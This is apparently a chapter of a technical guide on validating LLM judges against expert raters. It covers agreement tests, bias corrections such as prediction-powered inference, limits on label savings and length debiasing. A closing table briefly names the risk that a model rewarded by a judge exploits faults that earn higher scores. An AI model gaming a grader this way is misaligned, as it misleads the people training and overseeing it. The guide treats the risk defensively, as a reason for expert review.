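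4. Test whether the expert's advantage, d = ρ(expert) − ρ(judge), is clearly smaller than an allowance, ε. If it is, the judge "beats" that expert.
5. Repeat with each expert left out in turn. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

The calculation in step 4 is a t-test:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of answers and s is the standard deviation of the advantage across answers. A more negative t is stronger evidence that the judge is within the allowance.

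Running one test per expert gives the judge several chances to succeed by luck, so Calderon and colleagues tighten the threshold with the standard Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. With three experts, the judge beats all three if every p-value is below 0.027. Otherwise it beats two if the two smallest are below 0.018, or one if the smallest is below 0.009. An evaluator who tests several criteria should apply the correction to all the p-values together, but count how many experts the judge beats on each criterion separately.

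The allowance is made because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, and a smaller value if the raters often disagree.

The judge from the previous example shows how much the allowance matters. Experts A, B and C label 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and B and C give the same verdict on 86 of them. A agrees with B and C but the judge doesn't on 11 answers, the judge agrees with them but A doesn't on 6, and the other 83 are ties. So ρ(expert) is 0.94, ρ(judge) is 0.89 and d is 0.05.

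A was closer to the other experts than the judge was, but with an allowance of 0.2 the judge still counts as beating A (t = −3.6, p ≈ 0.0002). It does not with an allowance of 0.1 (t = −1.2, p ≈ 0.11).

The test needs few answers because its standard is so loose. For yes-or-no verdicts from three experts, d is exactly the difference between the expert's and the judge's average agreement with the other two. If experts agree with one another 85% of the time, a judge can therefore pass with an allowance of 0.2 by agreeing with them only slightly more than 65% of the time, provided there are enough answers to show that it does.

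Experts get the largest allowance because their time is the most expensive, but mistakes are most serious in medicine and law, which is a reason for a smaller allowance in those fields. Calderon and colleagues accept any value that the evaluator can justify, and list how serious mistakes would be among the considerations. In their experiments, nearly every judge passed with an allowance above 0.3 and nearly every judge failed with one below 0.05, so an evaluator who chooses the value after seeing the results can make almost any judge pass or fail.

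### Results on ten datasets

Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and a small Mistral model. The last two could not process images, so the tests with images covered only the other four. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no worked examples.

| Task | Raters | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
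| Emotional support for LGBTQ teenagers | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Comparing chatbot conversations | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of news summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | Trained workers | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained workers | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | Trained workers | 2 of 4 |
| Relations between words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Opinions in restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
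| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Describing abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |

Judges passed 2 of 18 tests against experts and 23 of 38 against other raters, even though the allowance was largest in the expert tests. When the researchers reduced it to 0.1, the best judge failed on all three expert datasets, regardless of how many answers were used. The tasks also differed between the two groups of raters, so expertise may not be the only reason for the lower pass rate.

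Putting four worked examples in the prompt helped two judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, pass the test on news summaries. No prompt produced a pass on chatbot conversations.

Overall results also hid large differences between criteria. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini passed overall on the emotional support dataset, but every judge failed on four of its ten criteria. On skin lesions, all the judges passed on colour but struggled with shape, such as whether a border was irregular. On summaries, every judge failed overall, although most passed on coherence and relevance.

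On a third summary criterion, factual consistency, the experts gave 89% of the summaries the top score, so a judge that always gave the top score would pass the test. The small Mistral model gave top scores far more often than the other judges did, which may be why it seemed to do well, scoring at least as well as a human rater on 87% of items.

To prevent this, the evaluator can weight the answers so that each verdict has the same total weight. But this can reduce the effective sample size. If only 5 of 100 answers are unacceptable, those five carry half the total weight, and by Calderon and colleagues' formula the sample is equivalent to only about 19 equally weighted answers, which is below the test's minimum of 30.

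The judge can also pass because the human raters do their job badly. Evaluators should therefore report how well the raters agreed with one another. If agreement was low, they should use an allowance below 0.1 and more answers.

An evaluator with only one expert can use a variant of the test. It treats the expert's labels as the reference and compares how well the judge and non-experts, such as junior staff, match them. A pass shows that the judge is a better substitute for the expert than the non-experts are, which is useful if they would otherwise do the grading. It does not show that the judge is as good as a second expert.

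### When different experts label different answers

The alternative annotator test compares the judge with individual annotators, so each of them has to label a substantial share of the sample. Busy specialists may manage only a few answers each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this situation. Each answer still needs three labels, but they can come from any three experts, so fifteen specialists could cover 100 answers by labelling 20 each.

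The test compares a panel of three experts with a panel of two experts and the judge:

1. Draw answers at random from the sample until there are as many as in the original. Some will appear more than once and others not at all, which imitates the variation between one sample and another.
2. For each answer, take three expert labels and replace one of them, chosen at random, with the judge's.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-expert panel, R(experts), and for the mixed panel, R(mixed).
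4. Calculate R(mixed) − R(experts) + 0.1 × (1 − R(experts)).
5. Repeat a few hundred times. The judge passes if at least 95% of the results are above zero.

The last term in step 4 is the allowance. It lets the judge increase the panel's disagreement by up to 10%, so it shrinks as the experts agree more. The mixed panel's alpha can be up to 0.04 lower than the experts' alpha if the experts' alpha is 0.60, but only up to 0.01 lower if the experts' alpha is 0.90.

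This is a much stricter standard than an allowance of 0.2 in the earlier test. Take the judge that disagrees with experts 20% of the time, when experts disagree with one another 15% of the time. Replacing one expert changes two of the three pairs in the panel, so disagreement in the mixed panel is (15 + 20 + 20) / 3 = 18.3%. That is 22% more than before, and the judge should fail. To be within the allowance, it would have to agree with experts about 83% of the time. (This assumes that the judge accepts about the same share of answers as the experts do.)

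Omar and colleagues checked the test with simulated raters whose accuracy they controlled. It passed 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters when given 100 items, and 98% when given 200. It passed fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. At any given rate of false passes, it passed more of the good judges than the alternative annotator test did.

They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, few of which involved specialist work. When the judges reasoned step by step before answering, they passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Giving each judge the best of up to five prompting methods raised this to 95. Better prompts probably explain some of the extra passes, but trying several prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck, so an evaluator should fix the prompt before the test.

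Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompting method, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of the 17 it was tested on. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness. People agreed very closely on that dataset (alpha 0.90), and even the best judge lowered the panel's agreement to 0.61.

One image dataset had known correct labels, which allowed a direct check. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

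The test is uninformative when experts barely agree, because the allowance becomes so large that a judge giving random answers can pass. In the simulations, this happened only when the human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2.

A judge can also pass while failing to reflect the views of a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed against the whole pool of raters, but three of them failed against the Latinx raters alone. An evaluator could run the same check by medical specialty or country, if each group supplies three labels per answer.

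### Pooled labels and disputed answers

Many researchers merge their experts' labels into a single verdict per answer, such as the majority or the median, and report how often the judge matches it. He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* how this makes the judge look better than it is. They reanalysed three software engineering studies, including one in which six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe changes to code. For half of the messages, their scores for how well the message explained the reason for the change differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

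On those disputed messages, GPT-4 seemed to outperform people:

| Comparison on disputed messages | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| People with one another | 0.40 |
| One person with the median of the other five | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with the median of all six | 0.63 |

A median, like an average, is easier to match than one person's score, so the first and third rows are not comparable. A person compared against a similar median did nearly as well as GPT-4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

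Sorting the answers by disagreement creates a second problem. Suppose three experts split two to one on an answer. Only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, so their rate of agreement on such answers is always 33%. A judge that guessed at random would match the majority half the time, and so would appear to agree more often than the experts do.

He and colleagues found the same effect in ratings of code summaries. In ratings of how well disputed summaries covered the code, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.43 higher than a person's. But when the researchers put a human rater in the judge's place and identified disputed summaries using only the other raters' disagreement, that person had a similar lead of 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python.

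Across all the items, the original studies' best judges scored below a person measured in the same way on every criterion, although the gap on code readability could be due to chance. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. Even on Java summaries that all three raters had scored alike for coverage, their alphas with those scores were only 0.58 to 0.68. Such errors are harder to excuse than errors on disputed items, because no human rater had given a different score.

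An evaluator should keep every expert's label and report the judge's results separately for answers the experts agreed on and answers they disputed. In each group, the judge's agreement with the experts should be compared with one expert's agreement with the others. With six or more experts, half can decide which answers are disputed and the other half can serve as the reference, which removes the effect of using the same labels to sort the answers and to score the judge.

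These groups will be small. If experts dispute 20 of 100 answers, a judge's 80% agreement on those 20 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. He and colleagues recommend that people keep reviewing disputed work, and that claims about replacing human reviewers cover only the criteria and levels of agreement on which the judge has proved reliable.

### When more than one rating is defensible

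Keeping every label does not preserve an expert's doubts if the rating form gives no way to record them. An expert may think an answer could reasonably be rated safe or unsafe, depending on how they read the criterion, but have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between experts because a single expert can accept both ratings.

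Suppose that 40% of experts consider an answer safe, 30% consider it unsafe, and 30% would accept either rating. If the last group chooses "unsafe" out of caution, 40% of the labels will be "safe". An LLM judge with the same 40/30/30 split might output "safe" when either rating is acceptable, which would make 70% of its labels "safe". The judge would then appear to disagree with the experts, although they differ only in how they label the answer when either rating is acceptable.

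As a remedy, Guerdan and colleagues propose having raters mark every rating they consider reasonable. In the example, 70% of experts would accept "safe" and 60% would accept "unsafe". The evaluator runs the judge several times to collect the same information from it, then measures how far its percentages are from the experts'. One suitable measure is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences.

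The rating method can change which judge ranks first. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including relevance, factual accuracy and toxicity. In the worst case, toxicity, the judge that won under forced choice performed 30% worse than the one their method selected. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came first under forced choice, while Mistral Small, the best judge when raters could mark several options, came seventh. Both models are old, so the example supports changing the rating form rather than choosing Mistral.

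When experts must choose a single rating, no later analysis can recover from those choices alone which other ratings they would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can be recovered only if the form has a separate option for every combination of ratings an expert might accept. For a yes-or-no criterion, this means adding one option, "maybe", and telling experts to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. This takes them little extra time.

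Whoever uses the results can then decide what to do with the doubtful cases. A hospital screening answers before patients see them might treat "maybe safe" as unsafe, while a developer comparing two systems might leave those answers out.

### What a pass cannot show

All these tests use experts as the standard, so they cannot detect errors that the judge and the experts share. If both follow a dosing guideline that went out of date last month, they will agree on the wrong dose. To find such errors, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the panel, such as a later biopsy result, an appeal court's ruling or a check of recent guideline changes.

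A pass is also weak evidence that the judge will catch rare, dangerous answers. If 2% of answers are dangerous, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, too few to show how reliably the judge catches them. Even if the sample contained five and the judge caught them all, its true detection rate could be as low as 55%, because a judge with that rate would still catch all five about one time in 20.

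To test for these failures, the evaluator has to collect dangerous answers deliberately, for example from incident reports or by having experts insert errors into sound answers. A judge that catches all 60 of 60 such answers probably detects at least 95% of failures of that kind. The collected answers should stay separate from the random sample because they would distort the overall agreement rate. They should include subtle errors, such as a correct drug at a dose that is wrong only for a patient with kidney disease, because a judge that catches obvious mistakes may still miss subtle ones.

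## Correcting judge scores with a few expert labels

An LLM judge that agrees closely with experts can still give the wrong figure for a system's overall quality. If its mistakes mostly favour the system, its average score will be too high however many answers it grades. With expert labels for a random sample of those answers, an evaluator can estimate this bias and subtract it from the average. The correction doesn't change individual verdicts, so it can't show whether a particular answer is safe.

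### How agreement can hide bias

Suppose a judge accepts 70% of 10,000 answers from a medical assistant. Experts label a random 100 of them:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept | 58 | 5 | 63 |
| Experts reject | 11 | 26 | 37 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The judge accepts 58 of the 63 answers the experts accepted (sensitivity 0.92) and rejects 26 of the 37 they rejected (specificity 0.70). It agrees with the experts on 84% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.64. In 11 of its 16 errors, the judge accepts an answer the experts rejected, so the true acceptance rate is probably below 70%.

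Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge that agrees with experts at a rate of *r* can have a bias of up to 1 − *r* in either direction. At 84% agreement, the share of a system's answers that the judge accepts could be 16 points too high if every error were a wrong acceptance, 16 points too low if every error were a wrong rejection, or correct if the errors cancelled. If the bias can also differ between systems, 84% agreement guarantees that two systems are ranked correctly only if their true rates are more than 32 points apart. Leading systems often differ by a few points at most, and guaranteeing the correct order for a two-point gap would require more than 99% agreement.

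That is the worst case, but the bias changes with the quality of the system even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

judge's rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The judge in the example would accept 61% of answers from a system whose true rate is 50%, and 86% from one whose true rate is 90%. Its scores are too high for systems with a true rate below 79% and too low for those above it. The gap between any two systems' scores is also only 62% of the true gap.

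Dorner and colleagues show how badly this can distort a ranking. They simulated a series of steadily better models by taking Claude Sonnet's answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and correcting more and more of its mistakes. They then scored these models using GPT-4's answers as the key. GPT-4 got 84% of the questions right, but the resulting ranking was badly wrong because the key marked a better model's correct answer as a mistake whenever GPT-4 had answered incorrectly.

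### Adjusting by sensitivity and specificity

Solving the formula above for the true rate gives the simplest correction:

true rate = (judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the medical assistant, the corrected score is (0.70 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.70 − 1), or 64.5%. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges.

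The denominator is Youden's J, here 0.62. Dividing by it magnifies any error in the numerator 1.6 times, and a J of 0.2 would magnify it five times. The margin of error also has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates:

margin = (1.96 / J) × √[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − θ)² × *q₀*(1 − *q₀*)/*n₀* + θ² × *q₁*(1 − *q₁*)/*n₁* ]

Here *p* is the judge's rate over *N* answers, θ is the corrected rate, *q₀* is the specificity measured on *n₀* bad answers, and *q₁* is the sensitivity measured on *n₁* good ones. Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more accurate when there are few labels. In the example, the margin is 11 points. The 100 expert labels alone give 63% with a margin of about 9 points, so using the judge this way makes the estimate less precise.

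With unlimited judge scores and randomly chosen expert labels, adjusting the judge's scores with those labels beats using the labels alone only if the squared correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts is above 0.5. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. The adjustment still removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

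### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not estimate the two error rates separately. It takes the judge's average and adds the average difference between the experts and the judge on the labelled answers:

estimate = judge's average on all answers + (experts' average − judge's average on the labelled answers)

For the medical assistant, this is 0.70 + (0.63 − 0.69), or 64%. The same formula works for graded scores, and the evaluator doesn't need to know why the judge is biased. If the labelled answers are a random sample, the estimate is right on average even with a very poor judge.

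A poor judge does make the estimate less precise, because the differences between its scores and the experts' vary a lot. A tuned version called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

When λ is 0, the estimate does not use the judge's scores, and when λ is 1, it is ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. When judge scores are plentiful, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is the covariance between the judge's and the experts' scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. In the example, this λ is about 0.68, so the estimate is 0.63 + 0.68 × 0.01, or 63.7%.

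The table compares the methods for a true rate of 64.5%, 100 random expert labels and unlimited judge scores.

| Method | Margin of error | Expert labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 9.4 points | 100 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 11.0 points | 72 |
| PPI | 7.7 points | 148 |
| Tuned PPI | 7.1 points | 172 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is more precise than the sensitivity–specificity adjustment in large samples. The adjustment's main advantage is that an evaluator can sometimes reuse the error rates.

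Even a judge with a high kappa needs correcting. Arawjo (2026) shows this in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using evalstats, a free package that applies PPI to common statistical tests. Six LLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini, graded 860 essays that English learners wrote on four topics. The average of their scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with trained raters on a sample of 30 essays per topic.

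The raw judge scores differed between topics, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about twice in 10,000 trials. Yet the trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference. The judges scored one topic 0.15 points too high and another 0.06 points too low on a five-point scale. After correction, the difference was no longer significant. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of labelled essays, the corrected test showed a false difference in 5% of them, the rate it is designed to allow.

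In Arawjo's simulations of five-point scores, false findings were most common when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a more consistent judge has less random error, so even a small bias towards one system becomes statistically significant. For yes-or-no verdicts, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but a judge with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings in about 37% of trials in one simulation.

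### How many expert labels a judge can save

The figure of 172 in the table comes from a formula by Dorner and colleagues. They call the saving the sample efficiency factor, meaning how many times more expert labels would be needed for the same precision without the judge's scores. For yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased correction can achieve a factor above

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts. It depends on the true rate θ, the judge's rate *p* and the sensitivity:

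ρ² = θ/(1 − θ) × (sensitivity − *p*)² / (*p*(1 − *p*))

In the example, ρ² is (0.645/0.355) × 0.22²/0.21, or about 0.42, and the factor is 1/(1 − 0.42), or about 1.72. Extra judge scores can't raise it, because the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 100 labels to measure the judge's errors. With fewer judge scores, the factor is smaller. By a formula Arawjo gives, 100 expert labels combined with judge scores give as precise an estimate as 161 expert labels alone if there are 1,000 answers in total, and 139 if there are 300.

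A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose 90% of answers are good and a judge accepts a random 90% without reading them. It agrees with experts 82% of the time and has no bias, but its scores are uncorrelated with the experts' labels (ρ = 0), so they provide no information about which answers are good.

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that the factor is at most two when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. The exact condition is that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the experts accept the system's answers. The proof also assumes that the judge and the experts give yes-or-no verdicts, that the answers experts label are chosen at random, and that the correction is unbiased and uses only the verdicts.

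An example with a strong system shows why the limit holds. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good and the judge agrees with the experts on 90, so it makes ten mistakes. Its verdicts are most informative if it rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones. All 80 acceptances are then correct, but half the rejections are wrong. The experts' verdicts have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. Once the judge's verdicts are known, only the 20 rejected answers remain uncertain, which leaves a variance of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.05. The judge therefore reduces the variance by a factor of 0.09/0.05, or 1.8. This factor approaches two as the system improves, but never exceeds it.

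This rule doesn't apply to the medical assistant, because the judge agrees with the experts on 84% of answers and the assistant is right on only 64.5%. If the assistant improved to 90% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the rule would apply and ρ² would fall to 0.28. Combining 100 expert labels with the judge's scores would then give an estimate only as precise as one from 140 expert labels alone. A judge therefore tends to save less expert time as the systems it grades improve.

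In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were usually smaller than the twofold limit. On MMLU, the best possible savings factor was below two for every combination of judge and model except when the leading models of 2024 graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. It was often well below two, even when GPT-4 graded weaker models such as Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers were used in place of experts' choices, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it. These judges are several generations old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the system it grades, so it still applies when newer judges grade equally new systems.

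### Ways round the limit

The most promising way around the limit is to make grading easier than answering. A judge given an expert's reference answer or a list of criteria may spot errors it would have made itself. The Mayo Clinic's judge ran on the same model as the assistant it graded but had clinical guidance in its prompt, and its sensitivity and specificity imply a ρ² of about 0.70. With unlimited judge scores, 100 expert labels would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 336 expert labels alone.

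Another option is to use a much stronger judge. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, the limit rises from two to four. Such a judge is rarely available for the newest systems, but many organisations use smaller, cheaper models that a leading model could grade.

Graded scores can also help, because they show how sure the judge is. Dorner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B estimate the probability that each MMLU answer was correct, rather than give a yes-or-no verdict. This increased the saving in labels for every model they tested. The saving was slightly more than a factor of two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

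Some methods accept a little bias in exchange for precision, so the proof does not cover them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a plausible range. The method calculates this range from the expert labels, so it narrows as labels accumulate. For the medical assistant, it would keep the judge's sensitivity between about 0.87 and 0.95 and its specificity between about 0.61 and 0.78.

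The average squared error was up to about 9% lower than with methods that treat all answers alike. When the researchers grouped answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately, the error was up to about 30% lower than with the best alternative. The gains were largest with few labels. But if the true error rates lie outside the allowed range, the restriction biases the estimate.

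### Small samples

In large samples, tuned PPI is never less precise than expert labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that tuned PPI can be less precise in small samples, because it also uses the labels to estimate how much weight to give the judge. For scores that follow a normal distribution, tuned PPI helps only if the correlation between judge and experts exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100. The correlation in the example is 0.65, well above both, so this is mainly a problem for weak judges and very small samples.

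Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the estimate also introduces a small bias and tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a remedy called cross-fitting, in which the evaluator splits the labels in half, chooses the weight on one half and calculates the estimate on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the results. Because each half has fewer labels, the correlation has to be higher, at least 0.35 with 20 labels and 0.14 with 100.

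Confidence intervals can be too narrow when the evaluator uses the labels to fit a whole prediction model rather than a single weight. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 87.1% of the time. Cross-fitting raised this to 94.0%.

Arawjo's simulations also suggest rules of thumb. With a ρ² of 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, adding judge scores makes the expert labels as informative as roughly 1.5 times as many. Below a ρ² of 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. Evalstats doesn't correct scores with fewer than 15 expert labels per system, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. Even then the gain can be modest. With 30 labels, 300 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the estimate is about as precise as one from 47 expert labels alone.

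*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides a test for evaluators who only need to know whether a system meets a safety limit. Suppose a clinic will use an assistant only if fewer than 25% of its answers are unacceptable. The judge in the example rejects 70% of bad answers and 8% of good ones, so it would reject 23.5% of answers from an assistant exactly at the limit. If the clinic knew these error rates exactly, it could approve an assistant when the judge rejected fewer than about 23% of 10,000 answers. Because it has measured them on only 100 answers, it has to lower that threshold to about 18% to keep the risk of approving an unsafe assistant at 5%.

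Feng and colleagues find that this test is better than one based on expert labels alone only if the judge is accurate enough. PPI was usually more likely than their test to approve a safe system, but their test has the advantage of showing how each of the judge's error rates affects the decision.

### Reusing a correction for another system

PPI requires expert labels for every system under evaluation. If the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate on every system, the sensitivity–specificity adjustment may need fewer labels, because an evaluator can measure those rates once and reuse them.

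Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma 3's lead in percentage points, with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. A negative number means Qwen 2.5 appeared better.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −3.8 | −11.5 |
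| One set of error rates for both systems | −5.7 | −21.8 |
| Separate error rates for each system | −0.8 | −6.6 |
| Tuned PPI | −0.8 | +13.7 |

In biology, reusing the error rates gave a worse result than no correction. The 95% interval ran from −34 to −12, which was strong evidence for the wrong system. The judge was much better at grading Qwen 2.5's answers (J = 0.53) than Gemma 3's (J = 0.18). Using separate error rates for each system gave an interval from −64 to +35, which is too wide to be useful. Tuned PPI ranked the right system first but greatly overestimated its lead.

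Fiedler recommends measuring J for each system and reporting the difference between them with a confidence interval. If the difference is clear, the evaluator should not use shared error rates, but sharing them can be unsafe even without a clear difference. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been zero, yet the shared correction found a significant lead for Qwen 2.5 when the systems were almost equal. A report should therefore state how many expert labels each system had, which correction the evaluator used, and whether the systems shared error rates.

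The evaluator also has to measure the bias again after changing the judge's prompt. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers kept the answers the same and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts in the prompt's worked examples. When most of the examples were "yes", the judge accepted far more answers than people did, which raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal excess of "no" examples had no such effect. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the judge's individual verdicts more reliable.

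### When the labels are unrepresentative or wrong

All these corrections assume that the judge behaves on the labelled answers as it does on the rest. The easiest way to ensure this is to choose the labelled answers at random, but evaluators often have reasons to choose them differently.

Suppose experts check for mistakes by reviewing only the answers that the judge rejected. In the medical example, they would find that about 17% of those answers were acceptable. PPI would add these 17 points to the judge's 70% and report a rate of 87%, although the true rate is 64.5%. The estimate is too high because the sample includes none of the bad answers that the judge accepted. The other correction would give no estimate at all. With only rejected answers in the sample, sensitivity would appear to be 0 and specificity 1, so the formula would divide by zero.

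A less extreme case is a sample with equal numbers of good and bad answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on this sample as elsewhere, the adjustment still gives 64.5%, which is why Lee and colleagues prefer it. PPI gives 59%, because the judge overestimates the share of good answers by 11 points on the balanced sample but only 5.5 points on the full set. The tuned version gives about 56%.

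If experts label mostly difficult answers, the judge's error rates on those answers will differ from its error rates on the full set. If its sensitivity were 0.80 and its specificity 0.60 on the difficult answers, the adjusted result would be 75%. An evaluator who wants more labels for some kinds of answer can still choose answers at random within each kind, then weight the results by how common each kind is in the full set.

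Errors in the expert labels also affect the result. The corrections estimate how often these experts would accept the answers, so if the experts' acceptance rate is five points too high, the corrected figure will also be five points too high. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to allow for this if the experts' error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. Evaluators in specialised fields can rarely count on either condition.

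### Removing a preference for length

Some evaluators try to remove a known bias without expert labels. If a judge seems to favour long answers, for example, they fit a statistical model to estimate its preference for length and subtract the estimated effect from the scores. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that comparisons between answers cannot provide this estimate.

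The usual model assumes that each answer has a quality θ and a length *x*, and that the judge tends to choose the answer with the higher θ + *cx*, where *c* is its preference for length. If a judge often chooses long answers, either it favours length or the long answers are better. Adding δ*x* to the quality of every answer and reducing *c* by δ leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the data fit both explanations equally well. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold provided no further information about *c*. The model still produces a "debiased" score, but only by assuming that length is unrelated to quality.

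That assumption is sometimes right. The LLMBar benchmark includes pairs of answers in which the worse one is deliberately more attractive. On one group of these pairs, correcting for length and formatting raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the correct choices from 58% to 86%, although the researchers had used known correct choices to fit the correction.

The correction makes the judge worse at identifying the best answers when longer answers tend to be better. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, longer summaries tended to get higher ratings. After the preference for length was removed, the judge identified 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the share of the best answers it identified fell from 58% to 52%. The same could easily happen in specialised fields. For example, a discharge summary may be longer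 because it includes a drug interaction that a shorter one omits.

Xu and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to collect a few trusted comparisons, for example from experts, and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more trusted comparisons, this rule never applied a harmful correction in tests on 60 sets of answers. But even with 40 comparisons, it accepted only 59% of the helpful corrections. The other remedy is to write the same content in a short and a long version and have the judge compare them. Because the content is the same, any consistent preference must come from the length.

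The correction may also be unnecessary. On test answers whose length was unrelated to their quality, it helped five cheaper judges, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini. It made no difference to GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.8, which already identified the best answers, and it slightly worsened Claude Haiku 4.5's results.

An evaluator who needs only a system's average score can use prediction-powered inference (PPI) without knowing why the judge is biased. Arawjo simulated a judge that favoured longer feedback and had it grade 60 pieces of feedback from each of two versions of a system. The new version was better by 1.5 points out of 25, but its feedback was shorter, and its raw judge score was 0.08 points lower than the old version's. After correcting the scores with 15 expert labels per version, PPI estimated that the new version was 1.43 points better.

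## Dividing the work between judges and experts

After testing a judge, an evaluator has to decide which answers the experts will read. The choice depends on what people will do with the judge's verdicts. A judge that is good enough to sort a developer's drafts may be far too lenient to decide whether a hospital can use a system.

### Matching the arrangement to the use

| Use | Judge error that matters most | What experts must still see |
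|---|---|---|
| Sorting drafts during development | Overlooking one kind of fault every time | A few accepted and rejected drafts from each version |
| Ranking systems | Favouring one system over another | A random sample of every system's answers |
| Publishing a score | An average that is too high or too low | A random sample of the answers behind the score |
| Approving a release | Accepting dangerous answers | A random sample, a separate set of dangerous answers, and every answer the judge flags for serious harm |
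| Rewarding a model in training | Any fault that earns a higher score | New answers after each round of training, including the highest-scoring ones |

During development, one wrong verdict does little harm because the developer will test many more drafts. A fault the judge always overlooks is more serious, since the developer will never fix it. Experts should therefore read some of the drafts the judge accepted.

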